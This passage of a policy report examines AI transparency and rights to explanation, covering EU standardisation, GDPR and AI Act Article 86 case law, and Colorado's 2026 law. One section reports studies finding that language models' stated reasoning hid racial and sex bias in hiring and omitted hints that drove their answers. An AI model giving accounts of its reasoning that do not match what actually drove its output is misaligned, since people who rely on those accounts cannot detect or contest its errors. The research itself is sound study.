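- **How:** The model lowered her score because of an 18-month gap in employment.
- **Why, and what it means:** The tool measures how closely a CV resembles those of people whom certain firms hired in the past. A score of 55 is not a prediction that she would do the job badly.

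With only the first answer, a recruiter has a record. With only the second, she knows about the gap but might assume that gaps predict poor work. The third would let her use the score sensibly, and it is the closest to what Article 13 requires, that deployers can interpret the output.

Unlike NIST, ISO/IEC 22989 assigns "Why?" to explainability, so a contract that promises "explainability" will mean different things to a buyer who follows NIST and a seller who follows ISO. NIST's scheme also has no test for whether an answer is true. An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), included the principle of "explanation accuracy", which says that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Neither NIST document sets a numerical threshold for accuracy.

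### Whether the standards are clearer than the laws

ISO and NIST both separate explanation from general information about a system, whereas the AI Act's recital puts traceability, explainability and notices to the public into one definition. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticize the Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. Their criticism fits the 2021 draft, whose Article 13 they quote, better than the final text. They propose their own definitions but give two for transparency. One covers every method that conveys the meaning of a result to users, and the other concerns whether people without technical training can understand a system's inner workings.

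The standards cover the other four meanings less well. ISO/IEC 22989 combines disclosure and documentation under "appropriate information". Provenance in these documents mostly concerns training data. Separate technical standards such as C2PA cover the marking of AI-made content, though NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI also addresses the origin of content. None of the six includes auditability in its definition of transparency, but IEEE 7001 comes close by giving certifiers and investigators their own transparency scales.

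The documents mainly list topics, methods or processes rather than set thresholds. This is partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the quality of explanations, so a committee can hardly set a minimum score. Teodorescu and colleagues report that reviews of existing measures have concluded that the field still needs more quantifiable and general ones. That excuse doesn't apply to performance figures for women and men, which require only arithmetic.

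### How a European standard gains legal force

EU product law has relied on standards for its technical details since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure for giving them legal force in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act it has five steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. It did so in 2023 and replaced the request in 2025 with one covering Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43.
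2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard.
3. National standards bodies vote and comment on the draft in an enquiry, in which the public can also comment.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act and the request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The fifth step creates the presumption of conformity, which means that a provider following the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. The standard remains voluntary, so a provider can still prove compliance in another way. ISO/IEC 12792 is already a European standard, and DIN Media's *Information technology* (2026) offers a 61-page German version from €155.30, but publication and European adoption alone do not create the presumption.

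EN 18286, the first standard to complete the process, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so it does not give the maker of the CV tool a presumption of conformity with Article 13.

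The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act and found it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to other people.

### Where the work on transparency stands

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 no longer covers transparency. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, still described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a listing from the Serbian standards institute, had transparency and human oversight in a separate part 3. The text that went to enquiry in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers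 only logging, and its number is misprinted as 18226-1 at the top of its pages. The July data sheet from Luxembourg shows a further split, into three parts.

| Draft | Subject | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Went to enquiry in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry ended on 7 October |

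The date for transparency comes from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page at DIN, the German standards body. The page is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", the former subject of part 2, but its abstract describes transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the same abstract under the title "Transparency", so the German title is probably out of date.

Transparency is therefore the last of the three to reach the German public. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that DIN published the human oversight draft a month before its nominal edition date and allowed two months for comments. On the same pattern, the transparency enquiry would run from December 2026 to February 2027. EN 18286 took effect about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. At that pace, the transparency standard would take effect in autumn 2027, weeks before the high-risk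 rules start to apply to hiring and lending on 2 December. In a newsletter item of 28 October, CEN-CENELEC (2026) refers to the "final stretch" before publication, which sounds optimistic for the transparency standard.

The transparency text might resemble the logging draft, which ties logging to purposes such as analysing situations that could endanger fundamental rights, detecting substantial modifications and helping deployers monitor the system. The provider has to determine which events serve those purposes. The table of contents itemises what to record only for remote biometric identification, including the reference database and the people who reviewed a match. The maker of the CV tool would have trouble arguing that a log of start times and crashes was enough, but no clause heading mentions individual scores.

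The work was behind schedule before the split. The 2023 request had set a deadline of April 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts that February, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together. The quality management draft later failed its first enquiry, which closed in January 2026 and produced 1,288 comments, according to ETUC.

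By then, CEN and CENELEC had decided to save time by skipping the formal vote that normally follows a successful enquiry. This measure is exceptional and temporary, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Without the vote, they address enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, so they may publish the transparency standard with a gap that a consumer group spotted in the draft.

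Article 13 will apply even if no transparency standard is ready in time. Providers can draw on ISO/IEC 12792 or the European draft, but doing so won't give them a presumption of conformity. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" as a substitute. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but it left open issuing guidance and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, so a missing standard means more outside scrutiny for them.

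### Who should decide questions of rights

Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups "when appropriate". The transparency standard could specify when the manual for a CV-screening tool must compare its performance for women and men, or it could leave that to providers. Either way, its drafters will be making a decision about discrimination that the legislators left open.

Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that private bodies dominated by large companies were making such decisions behind closed doors. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The organisation wanted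 JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part, and the Commission has no record of the experts' employers.

Groups that represent the public can take part but have little power. In slides that CEN-CENELEC (2026) published from a January event, ETUC called its right to give an opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The national bodies hold the votes, and ETUC doesn't have an expert in each of the 34 member countries. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the committee that represents employers, workers and civil society in the EU, says standards must remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights, a limit that will be hard to keep to in a transparency standard for hiring software.

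The Commission replied that it reviews every standard before citing it, that member states and the European Parliament can formally object afterwards, and that anyone can comment during the enquiry. It argued that turning legal requirements into specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also funds other groups, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their standards work. It also argued that the court's ruling on access does not cover drafts and minutes, because they are not law.

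The Commission's evidence on membership is weaker. It cited a survey as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. According to ETUC's newsletter, 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and the sample may not be representative. More than half of the respondents could be as few as 74 people, or 38% of those eligible. Outsiders also cannot tell how independent the experts classed as independents are unless consultants name their clients.

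In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not ruled on access to minutes and lists of participants. In a decision of 25 November, reported in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission's review of the standards is substantive, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

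That finding counters the charge that nobody accountable checks the standards, but the Commission's own review criteria still conflict. Under those criteria, a harmonised standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and should also avoid interpreting the law. A rule that told the maker of the CV tool which groups to report on would interpret "when appropriate", while a rule that avoided interpreting the phrase would let the company choose the groups.

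## The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 13 and its future standard concern what a bank or employer learns from the provider. A person whom the bank refuses has to rely instead on Article 86 of the AI Act and on provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has given people in the EU rights over data about themselves since 2018.

### Two rights with different triggers

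Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can state her view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is not binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

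Article 86 of the AI Act is more explicit than the GDPR provisions. The table compares them with the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

| | GDPR Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The person whose data the organisation uses | Anyone who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must answer | The "controller", which can be a credit bureau | The deployer |
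| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those a deployer takes on the basis of an Annex III system's output, with the same kind of effects |
| What she receives | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Limits | Other people's rights and trade secrets, weighed case by case | Critical infrastructure systems; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already gives the right |

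The last limit makes Article 86 a fallback. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, it can still be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The clearest gain is in decisions that involve a person. A recruiter who reads the CV tool's ranking and then chooses for herself has probably not made a solely automated decision, but her decision is still based on the tool's output.

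The Act does not define "clear and meaningful". The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* says the explanation should give people a foundation for exercising their rights, and *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says it must let them challenge decisions effectively. An employer could still answer: "The tool ranked 300 applicants, you came 212th, and our recruiter interviewed the first twenty." That explains the system's role but omits the reasons for the ranking, so it is incomplete if those reasons are among the "main elements of the decision". They should count, since the ranking determined who was interviewed, but the employer could read the wording differently.

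The start date of Article 86 is as unclear as that of registration. The article formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but applicants probably cannot use it until the high-risk rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. The exemption for older systems may limit Article 86 further because it covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. A bank using an unchanged older model might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under the Act.

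People have tried to use Article 86 anyway. A Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he replied that the article covered its automatic calculation of fees. The Sofia court sent 17 questions to the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither this case nor a second one could succeed under Article 86 yet, and that both had problems beyond timing. One obvious difficulty is that Annex III does not list phone billing.

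### The €10 phone contract

The leading case so far is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerns the GDPR. A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit bureau, which found that she could not be trusted to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain. The bureau went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The bureau had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that she could not work out from this how it had reached her score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so. It said the bureau had met its obligation, although the bureau had supplied nothing new.

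CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the bureau should hand over. The expert listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, since the information she had received showed her credit standing as very good, yet she had been refused a €10 contract because of the real assessment.

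The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The bureau must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used. It cannot refuse because the calculation is too complex. It must also explain why the actual result differed from the one it had reported to her.

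Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step is enough. The court derived this from the purpose of the right. CK needs the information to contest the decision, and a formula she cannot follow does not help her do that. The court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result. It did not forbid a bureau to supply the formula as well.

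If the bureau thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer sees. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake therefore cannot apply. The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that consumers still have no direct claim to see how a bureau weights their data, but calls compulsory disclosure to an authority a first step.

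The court was much less helpful on verification. The Vienna judges had warned that the right would be useless if a bureau could send false information. The CJEU replied that another part of Article 15 lets CK check whether the data about her are correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. A false account of the weights would breach the duty to describe what the bureau "actually applied", but CK would find it very hard to detect.

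### What national courts have done with the ruling

Lower courts have gone further than the CJEU on what an explanation must contain. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held that people must be told which inputs affected their score, how, and with what weight, and that a bureau's trade secrets do not justify withholding this information.

In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in the case of a woman who had asked for an explanation of her credit score more than seven years earlier. She had applied for a €5,000 loan in 2018, and SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, had given her a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk", although she had no negative entries. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA must now rank the factors by their influence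 on her score, say how changes in them would alter it, and state whether data about her neighbourhood played a part. It can keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The judges noted that SCHUFA had already announced a new score with twelve published criteria, which consumers could calculate themselves, and so had little left to protect. They ordered the regulator to act but let it choose how.

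The courts have been stricter about who can claim an explanation. Credit bureaus do not refuse loans themselves, so for years they could say that they made no decisions. But in a 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. That condition now causes most of the difficulty. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg) held that a mere possibility of influence is not enough.

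Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the lower court found that the company could refuse customers automatically based on such scores. The higher court set that judgment aside because nobody had established that the company had refused him anything. In a second ruling that day, described in PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, it held that general statistics used in a score are not personal data, even if the bureau selects them by a person's age and place of residence. It did not decide whether a bureau must reveal those statistics as part of the logic.

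On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four SCHUFA cases, which a court in Dresden must now hear again, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) says the decisive question is whether the company deciding on the contract relied heavily on the score. SCHUFA does not have to provide further information for now, but according to Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026), the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

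Applicants need help showing how the lender used the score, because the lender has that information and they do not. Article 86 could eventually help them more than its modest wording suggests, because it obliges the lender to explain the AI system's role in the decision. Applicants have to establish that role before they can claim an explanation from the bureau.

### One refusal, three truthful explanations

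Langenbucher and Bauer ask whether the CJEU's ruling truly enhances transparency. A small example shows why that is a fair question. Take the bank that refuses everyone below 60, and suppose that its model uses only three inputs:

**score = 40 + income − 2 × debt − 8 × district**

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. District is 1 for people from the areas the model marks down and 0 for everyone else. An applicant from one of those areas earns €36,000 and owes €7,000. Her score is 40 + 36 − 14 − 8 = 54, so the bank refuses her.

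The bank could explain the general logic: "Your score rises with income, falls with debt and depends on your address. You need 60 points and had 54."

It could instead report what each input contributed, which requires something to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000 and owes €5,000, and a quarter of applicants come from the marked-down districts. The average score is then 40 + 40 − 10 − 2 = 68, and the applicant's shortfall of 14 points breaks down like this:

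| Input | Weight | Her value minus the average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | 36 − 40 = −4 | −4 |
| Debt | −2 | 7 − 5 = 2 | −4 |
| District | −8 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | −6 |

Her address lowered her score more than her debts or her income did. But the bank could get a different breakdown, also arithmetically correct, by comparing her with the average applicant from her own district, who earns, say, €36,000, owes €5,000 and scores 58. In that comparison, her debt takes off 4 points and her income contributes nothing. Her district also contributes nothing, because everyone in the comparison has the same penalty.

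The third explanation is the smallest change that would reverse the result. She is 6 points short, so she would pass with €3,000 less debt or €6,000 more income. "Smallest" also needs a definition. If the bank weighs a euro of debt and a euro of income equally and measures the straight-line distance to the nearest passing point, the smallest change is €2,400 less debt together with €1,200 more income. A different address would have raised her score to 62, but a bank is unlikely to disclose this unprompted.

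An explanation of the general logic lets her check that the bank had the right address and figures. The first breakdown gives her grounds for a discrimination complaint. Following the advice about debt would get her the loan soonest if she has €3,000, but that advice omits the penalty, without which she would already have passed.

EU law does not clearly require any one of these types of explanation. Under the CJEU's ruling, the bank must identify the data it used, including her address. If it also told her "with €3,000 less debt you would have passed", that would look very similar to the statement the court was ready to accept. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, favours this type of explanation and expects the ruling to guide Article 86 too. The Wiesbaden approach would require a ranking of factors, but the district penalty ranks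 high with the first comparison group and low with the second, and the bank need not reveal its comparison groups. A regulator who wanted applicants to find such faults would have to prescribe the comparison group as well as the ranking.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Experiments provide little evidence that seeing a system's reasons helps people spot its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Participants relied more on the model's answers when they came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

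Even experts seem to be misled by biased AI advice, with or without an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from descriptions. Unaided, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example relied on a patient's age, cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, often parts irrelevant to the diagnosis, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. The 2.2-point difference could easily be chance.

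An older result is an even bigger problem for advocates of simple, open models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

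Explanations can help when they make an AI's advice easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's advice. In hard mazes, an explanation that was easy to check against the maze made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. By that logic, the loan applicant can catch a wrong debt figure, which she can compare with her own bank statement, more easily than a wrong weight.

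All four studies tested people who were using a system's advice, so they are better evidence about recruiters and loan officers than about rejected applicants. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) came closer to the applicant's position in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, where they asked 267 people to judge loan decisions with or without explanations, human oversight and a chance to contest. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The study measured perceptions, so it cannot show whether explanations help people challenge decisions successfully, which is the purpose the CJEU gave the right to an explanation.

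### When a language model gives the reasons

An employer that screens CVs with a language model may be tempted to ask the model why it rejected someone and forward the answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how far such answers can be trusted. They gave models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash hiring tasks with realistic detail about the company, and varied the signs of each candidate's race and sex. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this.

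Researchers at Anthropic found a similar gap in models trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models that Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested in 2023 did worse. When the correct answer to every sample question was "A", those models followed the pattern and almost never mentioned it. All these models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

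Under the CJEU's ruling, an explanation must describe what the company "actually applied", and a model's own account is weak evidence of that. The employer would get better evidence by running a paired test, like the one for the loan model's district penalty, on the same CV with and without the employment gap. The employer would have to repeat the test many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

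## Colorado's switch from a duty of care to notices and explanations

EU law gives a refused applicant an explanation in addition to the duties it places on providers and deployers. Colorado has replaced most such duties with notices and explanations. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

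### What the legislature removed

The 2024 Act's main duty required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful effects on a group as well as unlawful treatment of one person. The Act's other duties specified much of what that care involved, and a company that met them was presumed to have used reasonable care.

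| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Looking for discrimination | Yearly impact assessment and yearly review by the deployer | None |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
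| Developer's documentation | Included how it had tested for discrimination | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions |
| After a refusal | Principal reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human where technically feasible | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role; correction of data; human review where "commercially reasonable" |
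| Who can enforce it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The rights after a refusal therefore carry over from the 2024 Act. The legislature kept the provisions that dealt with individuals but dropped the requirement that companies look for patterns. Davis Polk, a law firm, counts the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the old Act's most controversial elements.

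Nobody knows how well those elements would have worked. Companies would have written their own assessments, which the attorney general could have seen only on request, and the law would not have required any outside testing. Because companies would have had to report discrimination they found, they would also have had some reason not to look for it.

The new law is broader in one respect, because its duties apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. The 2024 Act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the impact assessment.

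### One rejected applicant

Suppose an employer in Denver uses the CV-ranking tool that lowers scores for gaps in employment, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with an 18-month gap scores 55, and the employer rejects her on 1 March 2027.

The tool's maker should already have given the employer its documentation, including "known limitations". If the maker never tested the effect of employment gaps, it has no known limitation to report on that point. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado attorney general's Department of Law asked the public whether developers should have to disclose their tests, or admit that they had done none.

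When she applied, the employer had to tell her that it would use the tool and how she could find out more. A prominent link near the application form is enough.

By 31 March, the employer must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The employer must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the tool used.

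She can then ask how to obtain and correct her data. If the tool misread a date and she was working throughout, a correction could get her an interview. But she has nothing to correct if the gap is real, and the law does not require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

A human reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider primary evidence such as the CV, and must not default to the tool's output. The attorney general's first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gave the employer 45 days to finish the review and required it to suspend the rejection in the meantime "where possible". Suspension often won't be possible in hiring, because the employer will already have filled the job.

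If the employer ignores her, she cannot sue under this law. She can complain to the attorney general, who must first give the employer 60 days to fix the violation, unless it cannot be fixed or was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

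She can still sue for discrimination under other laws. The new law confirms that both the employer and the tool's maker can be liable, each according to its share of the fault, and it voids most contract terms that would shift one company's liability to the other. The employer must also keep records for three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU AI Act, but only those "reasonably necessary" to show compliance with the new law. The law's examples are version numbers, change logs and notes on mitigation, so an employer could argue that it need not keep the other applicants' scores.

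### "Materially influence"

Under the statute, these requirements apply only if the tool "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that its output was more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor and affected the outcome. Recruiters usually look at the score and the CV together, so how widely the law applies depends on how much weight counts as trivial.

The attorney general proposed two standards for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor was de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it could be de minimis if independent information played a "significantly larger role". If a recruiter sees the score of 55, telephones the applicant anyway and rejects her mainly because of the call, the decision would probably be covered under Standard 1 but not under Standard 2.

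Industry wanted the narrower test. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that Colorado's statutory threshold was much lower than that of California, whose rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the attorney general's choice of Standard 2 in a revised draft of 6 October. That standard brings Colorado closer to California because it takes into account whether the recruiter had the knowledge and authority to decide independently.

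The draft softened this by presuming that a score had materially influenced a decision if the recruiter saw the score and the decision matched it, unless the employer proved otherwise. Crenshaw objected that this "conflates correlation with causation", since a careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree. That is true, but only the employer can document what its recruiter relied on. Applicants in the German SCHUFA cases have struggled to prove such reliance, and Colorado's presumption means applicants there don't have to.

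The law does not cover a tool that someone uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But a summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification could keep her from getting an interview, just as a low score could.

### "Commercially reasonable" review and the content of the explanation

The August draft listed seven factors for deciding whether human review is commercially reasonable, including the harm, whether it is reversible, the deployer's size and the cost of the review. The deployer had to prove that a review was unreasonable. For severe and irreversible denials of "a basic human need", the draft presumed that review was reasonable. It gave housing as an example of such a need but did not say whether a job counts.

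The draft also allowed some very cursory reviews. In one example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was too low, and stops there. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which defines meaningful review as including the available primary evidence. Such a review also wouldn't help an applicant whom the CV tool penalises for a gap, because the tool is working as designed. But the draft did call for a fuller review where the tool "may have considered the wrong factors", so an applicant would do better to write that the tool had penalised her for raising children than to ask the employer to check again.

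The statute is vaguest about the explanation. It requires a description of the tool's *role*, while the 2024 Act had required the principal *reasons* for the decision. An employer could describe the role by writing, "We used an automated ranking to help choose candidates for interview." The August draft again required employers to give the reasons, and to do so specifically. They could not refer to "internal standards or policies", and had to disclose any score that was a principal reason. Under the draft, the applicant's letter might read: "Our automated system gave you 55 points out of 100, and we interview from 60. The main reason for your score was an 18-month gap in employment."

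The draft went further still, because a deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be breaking the law. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the nearest European equivalent, requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but does not expressly require them to be accurate. An employer that screened CVs with a language model and relied on the model's own explanations would have trouble meeting the Colorado draft's accuracy requirement.

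The attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The rules keep a presumption that a score or ranking influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision, and they take effect with the law on 1 January. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short notice at the October hearing, and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months. The attorney general said only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. An employer that sends a vague letter in January therefore probably faces little risk of enforcement.

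### Why the letters cannot show a pattern

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply to the Denver employer. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men have employment gaps. The tool gives a score below 60 to everyone with a gap, and a score of 60 or above to half of everyone else.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| With a gap, all rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Without a gap, half interviewed | 120 | 180 |
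| Interviewed | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |

Women get interviews two-thirds as often as men. The employer sends all 100 people with gaps the same accurate letter, which doesn't mention either percentage. If 50 women and 50 men had gaps instead, the employer would interview 37.5% of each group, and the applicant's letter would be identical. The disparity depends on who else applied and what happened to them, and an explanation of her score doesn't include that information.

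A better explanation would not help, because the letter is already true and specific. Changing the name on her CV to a man's would not help either, because the tool treats a man with the same gap in the same way. If the rejected women found each other and compared letters, they might notice how often gaps came up, but they would still need to know how many women and men had applied and succeeded. The employer could calculate the success rates for women and men in minutes if it had recorded applicants' sex. The August draft allowed but did not require deployers to send people aggregate statistics, such as the most common outputs and how many people received each.

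A gap of this size doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that a criterion is relevant to the job. But someone has to measure the gap before the two sides can argue about whether it is justified.

### Two assessments of the new law

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) favourably describes the revision as moving the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Much of the new law is indeed concrete. A rejected applicant can tell whether a letter arrived within 30 days and whether a date in her file is wrong, but she could not have judged whether an employer had taken "reasonable care", as the 2024 Act required. A company could also have produced a long impact assessment under that Act without changing anything.

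The rights may even expose patterns indirectly. A letter that names the tool and the reason for a rejection could lead an applicant to sue for discrimination, and the applicant's lawyers could then demand the records of everyone else who applied. This can happen only if the applicant suspects discrimination, a lawyer takes the case and the employer has kept the scores.

Consumer groups think the law is too easy to avoid. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and two other groups asked the attorney general to close loopholes in the statute. At the October hearing, EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but said many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

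Tighter rules on explanations would not close the larger gap, which is that the new law doesn't require developers or deployers to compare results across groups. As under the EU AI Act, employers have reasons both to make that comparison and to avoid it. The 2024 Act would have made the review compulsory. New York City requires published bias audits of hiring tools.

### The lawsuit and the federal government

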